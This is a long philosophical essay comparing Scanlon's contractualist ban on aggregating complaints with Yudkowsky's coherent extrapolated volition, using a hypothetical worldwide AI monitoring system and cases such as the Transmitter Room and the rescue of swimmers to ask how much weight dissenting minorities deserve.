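# Protecting Dissenting Minorities: Scanlon's Ban on Adding Up Complaints Compared with Extrapolated Volition

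## The question and the two ways of counting objections

How to protect dissenting minorities is an old problem in moral and political philosophy. Almost any rule that governs many people suits a few of them badly, and the question is whether the rest owe those few a veto, a hearing, compensation, or only an equal vote.

An AI system that applied one set of values to billions of people would pose the problem on a new scale. A person who cannot bear one country's laws can sometimes campaign against them or, as a last resort, move to a country with different ones. Objectors could not move away from a single system that decided everywhere who receives medicine, credit or electricity, and on what terms. If one in a thousand of its 8 billion users objected, that would be 8 million people. The system's designers have to decide beforehand how much weight to give an objection and what to weigh it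 against.

Two well-known proposals bear on this. One would have the designer justify every rule to each person who has to live under it. The other would have the AI work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and had thought longer, and then act on the combined result.

### Justifying a rule to each person, or combining everyone's wishes

The demand for justification to each person comes from T. M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher at Harvard. He first stated the theory in *Contractualism and utilitarianism* (1982) and developed it at length in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. A principle here is a general rule about which reasons are good enough for acting in a certain way. Cohen (2015), in *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*, gives the examples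 of lying and stealing, which are wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that allow them. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, traces the theory to a change in Scanlon's thinking. By 1982 Scanlon had stopped believing that the idea of well-being could play the role that moral theories of the best outcome gave it, and he turned instead to individuals' grounds for accepting or rejecting a principle.

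Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets calling his theory contractualism, because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, when he means it to rest on the reasons that individuals have. His 1998 book compared each person's objection only with the strongest single objection on the other side, so the number of people objecting did not matter. In 2025 he rejected that method as a mistake. Neither version covers AI. Scanlon's subject is how people should live with one another, so anyone who applies the theory to an AI system has to treat the system's operating rules as the kind of principles he discusses.

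The proposal to combine everyone's wishes, by contrast, concerned AI from the start. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked what a superintelligent AI ought to do. He assumed its builders had already solved what he called the hard part, which is designing a framework for its goals that does not lead it to wipe out humanity. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition was to get box B. To extrapolate a person's volition is to work out what they would want if they knew more, had more time to think and had more of the character they wish they had. Coherent extrapolated volition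 (CEV) does this for all of humanity, and the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes agree.

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition partly because he held that programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that a list of moral principles they chose themselves would make their errors permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an explanatory website, raises the obvious criticism that people want different things, so whoever picks the way of combining their wishes has in effect decided the result. It replies that some choices are less high-handed than others, and that acting on what everyone would predictably agree on is about the least high-handed one available. This reply seems right, but it leaves open what happens to the people who would not agree, and the criticism applies equally to a designer who picks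 Scanlon's method.

Scanlon offers an account of what makes an act wrong, while Yudkowsky offers a goal for a machine. Neither treats a spoken "no" as decisive, which a dissenter may not welcome. For a contractualist, the question is whether the objector has sufficient reason to reject the rule, given the reasons other people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that the test concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, not what they happen to reject. This helps people who are too frightened to complain and hurts those who object loudly with little reason. For Yudkowsky, the question is whether the objector would still object after learning more and thinking longer. A minority objector, meaning a member of a smaller group who opposes a rule that most people want or would want, therefore has to pass one of these tests before any counting begins.

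### Burdens, complaints and two kinds of adding

Suppose the residents of a block of flats are considering a rule that allows music in the courtyard until midnight. One of them is a nurse who gets up at half past four. Her *burden* is what she would lose under the rule, mainly sleep. Her *complaint* is the reason this burden gives her to reject the rule.

The burden a rule puts on someone can differ from the complaint they have against it. Almost any rule burdens everyone somewhat, and a curfew at eight would burden the other residents too, since they would lose their summer evenings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a burden on me is not enough to make my rejection reasonable. If every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else, and I am reasonable, I withdraw my objection. A complaint can also be graver than the material loss behind it. If the rule allowed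 music only under the windows of tenants of one race, those tenants would lose as much sleep as tenants picked by lottery, but they would also have an objection to how the rule picked them.

Scanlon adds that people have strong reason to want assurance as well as good outcomes, meaning justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways. A nurse who never knows which nights will be loud is worse off even on the quiet ones. Such assurance comes from the principles other people accept, which is one of his reasons for judging general principles rather than single acts.

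One bad night does the nurse little harm, but a hundred and fifty in a year may ruin her health or make her lose her job. Adding up the nights is *intrapersonal aggregation*, which means summing one person's gains or losses over time. Scanlon takes an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a single act of pollution costs any one person less than ten cents, or shortens their life by less than a minute, but many such acts together do each person serious harm. Nobody in this debate objects to this kind of adding, because one person bears the whole total.

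*Interpersonal aggregation* means adding up gains or losses that fall on different people. For example, we might add up forty residents' enjoyment of the music and weigh the total against the nurse's sleep. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest total well-being, depends on such sums.

The best-known case against adding up complaints is Scanlon's own, which *What We Owe to Many* (Suikkanen, 2004) retells. Billions of people are watching a football final when a transmitter falls on Jones, an engineer, and gives him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean cutting the broadcast for half an hour. If we add up the viewers' pleasure and subtract Jones's pain, the total is higher if we leave him there. A contractualist replies that nobody enjoys the combined pleasure of billions, so nobody can tell Jones how disappointing it would be to forgo it.

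This reply is good but incomplete. Nobody drowns five times either, yet most people would send the only lifeboat to a rock with five swimmers on it rather than a rock with one. If numbers should count for the swimmers but not for the viewers, the reason must be something other than the fact that no single person suffers the total, because that is true in both cases.

### The monitoring example

The rest of the comparison uses an invented case with numbers. An AI system manages essential services for the whole world: medical care, electricity, payments and transport. Its designers must choose between leaving these services as they are and routing them through continuous monitoring of each person's movements, purchases and health readings.

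Of 8 billion people, 7.992 billion would each gain a little from monitoring, counted here as 1 unit. They would wait less, pay less for other people's fraud, and occasionally have an illness caught early. The remaining 8 million would lose 100 units each. Some belong to communities that would have to give up their way of life because it is incompatible with constant observation. Others would refuse to submit and would lose access to the services. There would be no conflict if the system could exempt these people without losing the gains, so the example assumes that the gains depend on complete records.

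Both figures are totals over a whole life, so they already include the adding up within each person's life. Part of the 100 is assurance in Scanlon's sense. He thinks people have strong reason to want privacy, which includes being confident that nobody is looking as well as nobody actually looking. He also thinks that societies need conventions to define what is private and can draw the lines in different places, so the objectors cannot insist on one particular line. They can still point out that monitoring at all hours leaves hardly anything private.

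The gains across everyone add up to 7.992 billion units, and the losses to 0.8 billion (8 million people times 100 units). Monitoring therefore has a net gain of 7.192 billion units, so a designer who goes by the total adopts the rule.

The margin does not depend much on there being so few objectors. Let *p* be the share of the population that loses 100 units while everyone else gains 1. The total is positive when (1 − *p*) × 1 is greater than *p* × 100, which means when *p* is below 1/101, or about 0.99 percent. In a world of 8 billion that is about 79 million people, roughly ten times the minority in the example. The same formula gives the limit for other losses:

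| Loss to each objector, against a gain of 1 to everyone else | Share of the population below which the total favours the rule | Number of people, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1/11 | about 727 million |
| 100 units | 1/101 | about 79 million |
| 1,000 units | 1/1,001 | about 8 million |
| 10,000 units | 1/10,001 | about 800,000 |

The total depends on how badly the objectors fare, so a designer who uses it is not indifferent to them. But it depends on the number of beneficiaries in the same way. If the system serves one country of 300 million people, with the same 8 million objectors and the same loss for each, the gains are 292 million units against losses of 800 million, and the total counts heavily against monitoring. If the service then extends to the rest of the world, where by assumption nobody else objects, the total favors monitoring once there are more than 800 million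 beneficiaries, even though nothing has changed for the objectors. One can read this reversal as a defect of summing, or as a fair reflection of the fact that billions more people now have something to gain. Rejecting the rule has a drawback too, because 7.992 billion people then go without their unit.

Neither Scanlon nor Yudkowsky decides by this simple total, which serves here as a baseline for comparison. Under the method in Scanlon's 1998 book, the designer would compare one objector's 100 with one beneficiary's 1, and the objector would win however many beneficiaries there were. His 2025 view lets the beneficiaries' reasons add up, but only where they are relevant to the decision. Yudkowsky weighs both how strongly people would hold a wish and how many would hold it, so a few people with a strong wish can sometimes counter a mild preference held by many.

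The units are only illustrative, and Scanlon would object to treating them as more than that. An hour of pain is a quantity, but how strong a reason it gives someone is a further judgement. In his view, we have no clear idea of a reason's weight apart from judging whether it is sufficient against particular opposing reasons. He denies that reasons form what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "a mathematical whole", in which each reason adds the same fixed amount to every decision. A contractualist can therefore read "100 against 1" as shorthand for a grave loss against a slight gain, and ask whether the grave loss is reason enough to reject the rule. Someone who adds up complaints needs the actual ratio, because with 8 million objectors, a loss of 990 units each leaves the total in favour of monitoring, while a loss of 1,010 turns it against.

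## What the individualist restriction says

According to Scanlon's 1998 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for general behaviour "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement." "Informed" excludes agreement based on ignorance, and "unforced" excludes agreement under threat. Scanlon also assumes that everyone wants principles the others could not reasonably reject, so someone who only wants their own way is not applying the test.

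The double negative matters because people can reasonably accept a principle that they could also reasonably reject. Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability* explains that a person may, without being unreasonable, accept a principle that requires giving up something important for others, but it can still be wrong for the others to take advantage of that willingness. For example, a community whose faith teaches it to put up with whatever the authorities ask might accept continuous monitoring. If its members could reasonably reject monitoring, their willingness to accept it does not make it right.

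By "reasonable" Scanlon means what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. Disbelieving what one's evidence clearly supports is unreasonable in this sense, though it is not a moral failing. We can therefore conclude very little from the formula until we say which considerations count as reasons for rejecting a principle and what an objector has to weigh them against.

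### Three claims under one name

In his 2016 talk *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, Parfit describes the individualist restriction as the rule that in rejecting a principle we must appeal to its implications "only for ourselves and for other single people". People who discuss the restriction often mean more than this, because they tend to combine three separate claims.

One restriction is that a reason for rejecting a principle must be personal, meaning it must rest on how living under the principle would affect the objector's own life. Parfit calls this the impersonalist restriction. Other things can still matter. Scanlon thinks that we have reason to relieve the pain of animals and that ignoring it is a moral fault, but he places this outside what people owe to one another. In the monitoring example, a woman from one of the objecting communities can say that constant observation would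 end the life she knows, but she cannot add that the world would be poorer without her community's customs. The designer likewise cannot cite the scientific value of complete health records apart from what the science would do for particular people. Nor can anyone reject a principle on the ground that it permits something wrong, since the test is meant to determine what is wrong.

The restriction also requires that a reason for objecting belong to a single person. Each of the forty residents who enjoy music in the courtyard has a personal reason to want it, but each would lose only their own evenings, so none can object by citing the combined loss of all forty.

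The remaining claim, bilateral comparison, is that an objector has to weigh her reason only against the strongest reason that any one person has on the other side. Scanlon later gave up this claim and kept the other two, a position he defends in his 2025 paper.

Parfit includes bilateral comparison in what he calls the simplest form of the restriction, which may be one source of the confusion. But the restriction can hold without bilateral comparison. Suppose the woman may bring forward only her own loss, but has to consider the reason of every person who would gain from monitoring. Her reason is still personal and hers alone, but the number of people who would gain could now affect whether it is sufficient.

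### Jones and the football match

In 1998 Scanlon supported the restriction with a case known as the Transmitter Room. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him very painful shocks. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match is on, with an hour left to run. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait, so the choice is between an hour of severe pain for Jones and a fifteen-minute interruption for the audience. Suikkanen's retelling is more dramatic, with billions of viewers and a half-hour interruption.

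Scanlon asks whether it matters if the audience is one million, five million or a hundred million, and answers that the rescuers should not wait, however many people are watching. A hundred million viewers would together miss 25 million hours of football, or about 2,850 years. Someone who decides by the total has to agree that some number of viewers would justify leaving Jones where he is, and can only argue about how large that number must be.

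The argument for disregarding the total goes roughly like this:

1. Each person has one life, and a gain in somebody else's life does not make up for a loss in theirs.
2. Nobody enjoys the viewers' combined enjoyment. Each viewer has only their own fifteen minutes.
3. A consideration counts against a principle only if some person could put it forward on their own behalf.
4. So the strongest objection to switching off the transmitter is one viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of a match.
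5. Jones's objection to waiting, an hour of severe pain, is far graver.
6. A person can reasonably reject a principle if nobody has as strong an objection to the alternative.

Jones can therefore reasonably reject any principle that allows the rescuers to wait, and no viewer can reasonably reject a principle that requires them to act.

The claim about separate lives is hard to deny. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, accused utilitarianism of ignoring the separateness of persons. I may accept an hour at the dentist for the sake of ten years without toothache, because I am the one who gets the ten years. Jones gets nothing from the viewers' fifteen minutes. But a utilitarian can agree with all of this and reply that the viewers' enjoyment makes the outcome better without compensating Jones. Separateness shows that Jones still has a complaint after we have worked out the total,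 but not that his complaint is decisive. The viewers are separate people too, and a method that counts only one of them does not obviously respect that.

It is also true that nobody enjoys the total. Suikkanen connects this point with the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick and with Scanlon, who wrote in 1998 that the sum of the smaller benefits "has no justificatory weight, since there is no individual who enjoys these benefits" (quoted by Parfit). But this reason is not enough to support the conclusion. The number of swimmers on a rock seems to matter even though nobody suffers their combined loss. Nobody experiences the comparison between Jones's pain and a viewer's disappointment either; the person deciding makes it in their head. If moral arguments could only appeal to things that someone experiences, contractualists would have to give up their own comparison too.

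The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, that a consideration counts only if some person could put it forward on their own behalf. This step is closer to a statement of contractualism than to a premise offered to its opponents. The best argument for it concerns motivation. Politika points out that when I care about total well-being, I care about the quality of a state of affairs, and it is not obvious why this should have such authority over me. It is easier to see why I should care whether I can justify what I do to the people I do it to. If Jones asks why he was left there, the rescuer owes him a better answer than that total well-being was higher.

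Scanlon allows that defenders of adding up complaints have a case. He considers the utilitarian John Stuart Mill's argument that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Many philosophers have treated this as a plain fallacy. Scanlon suggests reading it as the claim that each of us has strong reason to care about everybody's happiness, even where it does not benefit us. That claim may be false, but it is worth taking seriously, and anyone who accepts it can explain why the total should matter to them.

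Few people would dispute that an hour of severe shocks is worse than missing part of a match. The sixth step is much more doubtful, and Scanlon later abandoned it. Even if people lead separate lives and nobody enjoys the total, it does not follow that Jones should consider only one viewer, since he could consider each of them. Parfit goes further and thinks the utilitarian's mistake is ignoring how burdens are distributed, not counting people.

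### One hundred against one

In the monitoring example, the designer compares two principles, one that permits the system to observe everyone continuously to provide better services and one that forbids it. The strongest complaint any one person has against permitting monitoring is 100 units. The strongest individual complaint against forbidding it is 1 unit, the small gain that each of 7.992 billion people would go without. On the 1998 method, the objector can therefore reasonably reject monitoring, but the beneficiaries cannot reasonably reject the prohibition.

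The size of the population does not affect the verdict of the bilateral test. If only one person in the world lost 100 units and everyone else gained 1, the total would favour monitoring by 7,999,999,899 units, but the test would still forbid it. The verdict also stays the same when the service grows from one country of 300 million people to the whole world, whereas it changed when the designer went by the total.

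The number of objectors does not count either. Suppose that without monitoring one woman would die young of an undetected heart condition, losing 1,000 units, and that monitoring would benefit no one else. The objectors would together lose 800 million units from monitoring, so the total would be overwhelmingly against it. But the bilateral test would now require monitoring, because her complaint against the prohibition would be 1,000 and the gravest complaint against monitoring would be 100. The test protects whoever has most at stake, whether or not they belong to a minority. That person will often be in a small minority, because a rule that hurt most people badly would rarely gain much support.

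In 1998, Scanlon left some room for numbers. Parfit describes two qualifications, that the number of people can break a tie between equal burdens and that it also counts when one burden is not much smaller than another. Neither helps the beneficiaries when a loss of 100 is compared with a gain of 1 each. If each stood to gain 90, numbers would count because the gain would be close enough to the loss.

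### Four rules that look similar

Scanlon's objector has to take other people's reasons into account and sometimes has to withdraw, so the restriction does not give each person a veto. If anyone's refusal were enough to block a principle, a single objector would stop monitoring, and the bilateral test has the same result. Politika gives the example of Peter and James, who have both had an accident. Peter has the worse injuries. James has a perfectly good personal reason to want treatment first, but he cannot reasonably reject a principle that sends the rescuers to Peter, because Peter could make a graver complaint against the opposite principle. If each of them had a veto, they could block both principles, and the rescuers would have no rule to follow. This is one reason Scanlon rejects the view of the American philosopher Gerald Gaus, who lets people assess a rule by their own values in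 a way that comes much closer to a veto.

Inviolable rights protect people in a different way. A designer who believed in an inviolable right to privacy would forbid monitoring in both versions of the example, and would let the woman with the heart condition die. The restriction contains no absolute rights, so even Jones has no unconditional claim to immediate rescue. If the station were also transmitting directions that a sailor needed to survive a storm, the sailor's complaint would be more serious and Jones would have to wait.

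Contractualists recognize rights, but as conclusions. Suikkanen describes how limits on what we may do to a person emerge from comparing individuals' reasons. Scanlon explains why it matters that the comparison comes first. Saying that people may keep their organs because they have a right to them does not explain to a patient who needs an organ why he should accept that. He is owed an account of what the right is and why it matters. But because the protection depends on the comparison, it may disappear if what others stand to lose changes. An objector who wanted a guarantee could fairly find this disappointing.

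Priority for the worst off is perhaps the rule contractualists are most likely to confuse with their own, since Jones is both the worst off and the person with the gravest complaint. Rawls's version, the difference principle, permits inequalities only if they improve the position of the worse off. He intended it for the main institutions of a society, and derived it by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in that society. In Scanlon's theory, people know exactly who they are and are moved by the wish to justify themselves to others.

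A medical case of Parfit's separates the two rules. He designed it as an objection to Scanlon, but it also serves to show the difference. Jack and several other people, all aged 25, have the same life-shortening condition, and their doctors can treat either Jack alone or everybody in a weaker way. With nine other patients, the possibilities are:

| Treatment | Jack lives to | Each of the other nine lives to |
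|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Strong treatment for Jack alone | 70 | 30 |
| Weaker treatment for everyone | 35 | 35 |

If the doctors treat everyone, Jack dies 35 years earlier than he could have. If they treat Jack alone, each of the others dies 5 years earlier than they could have. Jack has the largest complaint, so bilateral comparison favours treating him alone. A doctor who gives priority to the worst off would treat everyone, because then nobody dies before 35, whereas the others die at 30 if only Jack is treated. Most people would probably agree with that doctor. The contractualist can partly accommodate their view, since Scanlon accepts that a person's claim may be stronger if they are worse off. But this does not help much here, because all ten patients would die at 30 without treatment, so none of them starts out worse off than Jack. To favour treating everyone, the contractualist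 would have to count a loss of 5 years for more than a loss of 35.

Pairwise comparison, which philosophers associate with Thomas Nagel, comes closest to the bilateral test. It compares people's stakes two at a time and favours the outcome that spares someone the greatest loss. It gives the same answer about Jones as Scanlon's 1998 method. However, pairwise comparison is a way of reaching a verdict, while the requirement that a reason belong to a single person only limits the kind of reason an objector may bring. Someone can accept that requirement without using pairwise comparison, and this is now Scanlon's position.

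One can apply pairwise comparison directly to a single choice and its results, but Scanlon applies his test to principles, and this can reverse the answer. In another of Parfit's cases, which Scanlon discusses at length, a man called Grey could give one of his organs to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. If we compare only what each man would lose, Grey has to give up his organ. Most people think that giving it would be admirable but that he is not obliged to.

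### Why Scanlon judges principles and not single acts

Scanlon responds to the case of Grey and White by first considering life under a rule that transferred organs to whoever would gain most from them. White would keep the organ only until someone came along who would benefit from it even more, so the rule would make less secure the many extra years that gave him a reason to want it. Everyone would be both a possible donor and a possible recipient, so each person would have to weigh the hope of getting an organ against the loss of secure possession of their own. Scanlon thinks the reason for demanding the organ is then insufficient, though he allows that others may disagree.

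Scanlon takes the idea of security from Mill, who regarded it as an especially important part of well-being. Suppose I could break a promise to you whenever somebody else would gain more from my breaking it than you would from my keeping it. This might do more good than harm on any one occasion, but nobody could rely on promises. Your reason to reject the principle therefore goes beyond what you lose on that occasion. The same reasoning allows exceptions. A third party in desperate need could reasonably reject a principle on which promises bind whatever happens, and Scanlon does not think anybody can state in advance exactly how desperate the need must be.

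Principles also matter because small burdens pile up. Pulling a drowning child out of a pond is a small burden for a passer-by. For someone who lives next to a pond where children often play unsupervised, a duty to rescue them every time could take over much of her life. Her burden gives her a reason to reject a principle under which nobody has to make the pond safer, for example by fencing it or paying for a lifeguard, but Scanlon does not conclude that she may let a child drown.

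Suppose an objector to monitoring loses 100 units over eighty years, or about 0.0034 units a day. If the system could use her records on a given day to spare somebody else a loss of 0.01, a designer who judged that day by itself would use them, because 0.01 is more than 0.0034. He would do the same the next day, when the person who gained might be somebody else. After eighty years, she would have lost the whole 100 units to people who each gained very little. The designer compares 100 with 1 only if he judges the principle under which she has to live.

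Each objection also has to be general. According to Politika, a reason counts only if any person in the same position would have it. A woman who objects to monitoring because it would destroy a way of life built on seclusion gives a reason that others in her position would share. A private dislike of the company that runs the system would not count for or against a principle.

Scanlon adds a point that is particularly useful to dissenters. One person, thinking only about her own life, may sensibly decide that the chance of receiving an organ is worth the risk of having to give one up, while another may sensibly decide the opposite. If we reject the principle that lets people keep their organs, we take away an option that the second person had good reason to prefer, and her wish to decide for herself is a further reason against rejecting it. So the fact that billions of people would sensibly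 choose monitoring for themselves does not settle whether they may have it imposed on everyone.

The drawback of relying so much on security is that nobody knows quite how to weigh it. Scanlon admits that it seems clearer that Grey may keep his organ than that the balance of these reasons favours him. This is awkward because his theory is supposed to use that balance to explain why Grey may keep it. The designer of the monitoring system has the same difficulty, because part of the objectors' 100-unit loss is the loss of confidence that nobody is watching them. If he thought Scanlon had greatly overrated security and cut their loss to 20 units, the total would favour monitoring even more strongly, but the bilateral test would still compare 20 with 1 and forbid it.

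## When the claims of many may count against one

The bilateral test disregards numbers, which seems right as long as each of the many has little at stake. It is harder to accept when each has as much to lose as the one. Of the swimmers mentioned earlier, five are on one rock and one is on another. Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide drowns whoever is on the other. Each swimmer has the same complaint and the five cannot pool theirs, so the bilateral test gives her no reason to prefer the larger group.

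According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contractualist then seems to have to recommend tossing a coin, since any other rule gives somebody less than an even chance, and that person can reject it. John Taurek had already defended tossing a coin in 1977. As Otsuka (2000) explains in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Taurek's reason was that we treat the one and the many with equal concern and respect only if everyone has an equal chance of rescue.

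Flipping a coin saves three people on average, while going to the larger rock always saves five. If a million people were on that rock, about half a million would die on average if the rescuer flipped a coin. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) raised this as an objection to the individualist restriction, which may commit Scanlon to giving everyone an equal chance even though fewer people would survive.

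### The tie-breaking argument

In 1998 Scanlon tried to show that the lifeguard must save the greater number without adding up anyone's complaints. Suppose Anna is on one rock and Ben is on the other. Their complaints balance, so the lifeguard may go to either. Now suppose Clara is on the rock with Ben. If the lifeguard may still go to either rock, she decides as she would if Clara were not there. Clara can object that a principle permitting this gives no weight to saving her life. Scanlon concluded that her claim should break the tie.

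Otsuka objected that Clara's claim tips the balance only because Ben's has already offset Anna's. Clara's claim only ties with Anna's when the two are compared directly. Ben's and Clara's claims therefore defeat Anna's only together, and the restriction does not allow two people to object as a pair. Scanlon now accepts this. He says Clara's complaint that she makes no difference is a good objection to the bilateral test itself, rather than a further personal reason for her to reject the principle.

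Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, adds that a weighted lottery would also answer Clara's complaint. If the lifeguard gave the larger rock two chances in three, Clara's presence would make a difference, but Anna might still be saved. The argument also applies only when there is a tie to break. Most of us would think we should prevent a large enough number of cases of permanent paraplegia rather than one death, yet no single case is as bad as a death. To get a tie, we would have to add several cases together, and then it is unclear why enough headaches could not also tie with a death.

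Scanlon saw this difficulty in 1998 and suggested that lesser harms count only if they are serious enough to be *relevant* to the graver one. Zhang points out that Scanlon did not explain what makes a harm relevant, or why someone who accepts the individualist restriction may add up even the relevant ones.

### Parfit's case for dropping the restriction

Parfit thought that Scanlon should give up the restriction. One of his arguments is that it sometimes reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. In the case described earlier, Jack and his fellow patients would all die at 30 without treatment. Parfit pairs it with a case in which only Jack is so badly off:

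| | Jack lives to | Each of the others lives to |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30 | 70 |
| Treat Jack | 70 | 70 |
| Treat the others | 30 | 75 |

Parfit finds it fairly plausible that the doctors should treat Jack here, even if they could treat twenty or more others instead. The restriction supports this, because losing forty years is worse than losing five. But it also favours Jack when everyone would otherwise die at 30, which seems clearly wrong. The main difference between the cases is how well off the other patients are. Parfit concludes that we should treat Jack in the new case because he would otherwise be so much worse off than the others, not because he has the largest single stake.

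When all the patients start equally badly off, Parfit thinks the number of people who benefit matters. If the doctors treat everyone, Jack forgoes 35 years, which seven others gaining five years each would together match. Parfit thinks treating everyone would be better even with six others, or perhaps fewer, because the extra years would also be more fairly distributed. For Scanlon's theory to agree, each of the others would have to be able to object on behalf of the whole group. Parfit (2017) argues that a thousand people who could each have had five more years could reasonably reject a principle that gave one person twenty.

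The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Parfit's work. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The bilateral test favours sparing the one, since his complaint is greater by a day. A contractualist can reply that the complaints are close enough to treat as a tie, which the numbers can then decide. But a day of agony is a great deal of suffering, so treating the complaints as tied needs some explanation.

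These are strong objections to comparing only one person on each side. They are weaker against the rule that an objector must give her own reason, because she could give only her own reason and still have to consider everyone who opposes her, which is the solution Scanlon chose.

### How reasons add up in Scanlon's revised view

In 1998 Scanlon thought the problem with the swimmers case was that his theory conflicted with common sense. In the paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, he says he underestimated the problem. Contractualism requires principles that we can justify by taking everyone's reasons into account, and the bilateral test includes only two people's. He now thinks it was a mistake to bar interpersonal aggregation altogether.

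He begins with the reasons of a single person. A father is deciding whether to stay late at work to revise a paper. His wife would like his help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together, these reasons to go home can affect whether he has sufficient reason to stay. This doesn't require combining his wife's interests with his daughter's, because both are reasons for *him*, and one person's reasons can add up.

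Now suppose Anna is alone on her rock and five people are on the other. She wants to reject a principle that permits the lifeguard to save the five. Contractualism already requires her to consider other people's reasons, so each of the five gives her a reason not to reject the principle, and for her those reasons add up. Scanlon explains why they are enough with an idea from the philosophers Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar, that equivalent reasons *counterbalance* each other. Anna's reason to want rescue counterbalances that of one person on the other rock. That leaves four reasons not to reject the principle, and Anna has no other reason to reject it, so she cannot reasonably do so.

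This assumes that everyone has an equally strong reason to want rescue. Scanlon notes that this might not be true if, for example, the people on one rock were much younger.

It is harder to show that the lifeguard *must* save the greater number. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C on the other. Saving the three is wrong only if one of the four could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. W's reason balances A's, but B's and C's reasons still count against her. She cannot cite the deaths of X, Y and Z in reply, because they are not a burden on her. Scanlon calls this an asymmetry. Reasons against rejecting a principle add up, but a person who rejects one can cite only her own reasons.

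If the argument stopped there, the larger group could never insist on its rescue. Scanlon responds that a fair assessment of W's objection has to include all its effects. If she rejects the principle, A, B and C will drown, but X, Y and Z will live. The reasons of X, Y and Z do not make W's own reason any stronger, but they counterbalance those of A, B and C. Nothing is left to oppose W's reason, so it is sufficient.

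Scanlon admits that this argument may look convoluted for such an obvious conclusion. When everyone has the same at stake, it always gives the same answer as counting heads. But it also explains who would have a grievance if the lifeguard saved the three instead of the four. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked in 1967 who is wronged in such a case. If the only objection is that more people died than necessary, it is hard to name anyone in particular. On Scanlon's account, the lifeguard wrongs each of the four, because each could have rejected the principle she acted on.

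When the stakes differ, we also need a rate of exchange, such as the number of cases of paraplegia that would counterbalance one death. Scanlon has no general method for finding these rates and knows of no satisfactory one in any theory. He still thinks contractualism needs less information than utilitarianism, since it doesn't need a single scale for everyone's gains and losses.

### Why Jones is still rescued

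Even if lesser reasons can add up, Scanlon says that no number of football viewers outweighs Jones, because reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. He has no general account of relevance, but he is sure that it depends on more than how serious the harms are.

He points out that the television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match. Some may have planned their evening around it or paid a subscription. Their claim against the company therefore resembles a claim that it should keep a promise. Someone else's urgent need can justify breaking a promise, and Scanlon thinks Jones's pain clearly justifies interrupting the match. The company then has no obligation to any viewer to keep the match on, so there are no obligations to add up, however many people are watching.

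The same viewers' interests do count when the company has to schedule routine maintenance. The need for maintenance does not cancel its obligations to them, so it should choose a time when few people are watching. An interest of the same size can therefore matter in one decision and not in another.

Scanlon then considers viewers to whom nobody has promised anything. He argues that if even a paid subscriber's claim gives way to Jones's pain, a stranger's momentary enjoyment should too. This is less convincing, because a promise can lapse when an exception applies, whereas ordinary enjoyment was never an obligation that could lapse. Finally, he asks whether we owe it to a stranger to consider his brief enjoyment while someone else is in great pain. Most people would say no, but this is a moral judgement of the kind Scanlon's theory was supposed to explain. He accepts that relying on it weakens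 the theory's explanatory power, though he still thinks it is the best way to understand these cases.

### Which lesser claims count

Philosophers call these views *limited* or *partial* aggregation, because they add up claims in some conflicts and not in others. Kamm influenced Scanlon's thinking about relevance with a case in which we can either save A's life, or save B's life and cure C's sore throat. Curing the sore throat is a real benefit, but it seems a poor reason to let A die when we could have given A and B equal consideration.

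Zhang discusses two other versions. Alex Voorhoeve counts a claim only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim it competes with. His test is whether the person with the weaker claim would be morally permitted to favour herself if the choice were hers. I may save my own legs instead of a stranger's life, but I may not let the stranger die to spare myself a headache.

Zhang objects that what someone may do for herself can depend on facts unrelated to the size of her loss. Suppose a woman has solemnly promised to save a friend's life even if she loses both arms doing so. She may no longer choose to save her arms instead. But a third person choosing between her arms and the friend's life could not reasonably treat the arms as trivial, so her promise cannot make them irrelevant.

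Victor Tadros treats relevance as local, so a claim too slight to count against one competing claim may still count against another. On his view, headaches cannot offset a death, but they can offset other headaches on the other side of the same choice.

In his own account, Zhang tries to explain relevance instead of assuming it. He imagines a stamp collector who needs $900 for a rare stamp and stands to inherit from a healthy 72-year-old uncle. Most of us would say that the stamp gives him no reason to hasten his uncle's death. If it gave him even a weak reason, he could cite it when choosing which of two dying relatives should receive the only dose of a medicine, and that would be grotesque. Zhang says that the value of a human life *disables* such considerations. Someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table makes a similar mistake, because he misunderstands what kind of value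 the painting has, not just how much.

On this account, headaches give us no reason to act when the alternative is saving a life, although paraplegia still does. Zhang can therefore accept that preventing enough headaches would produce more well-being than saving a life, but deny that we should prevent them instead.

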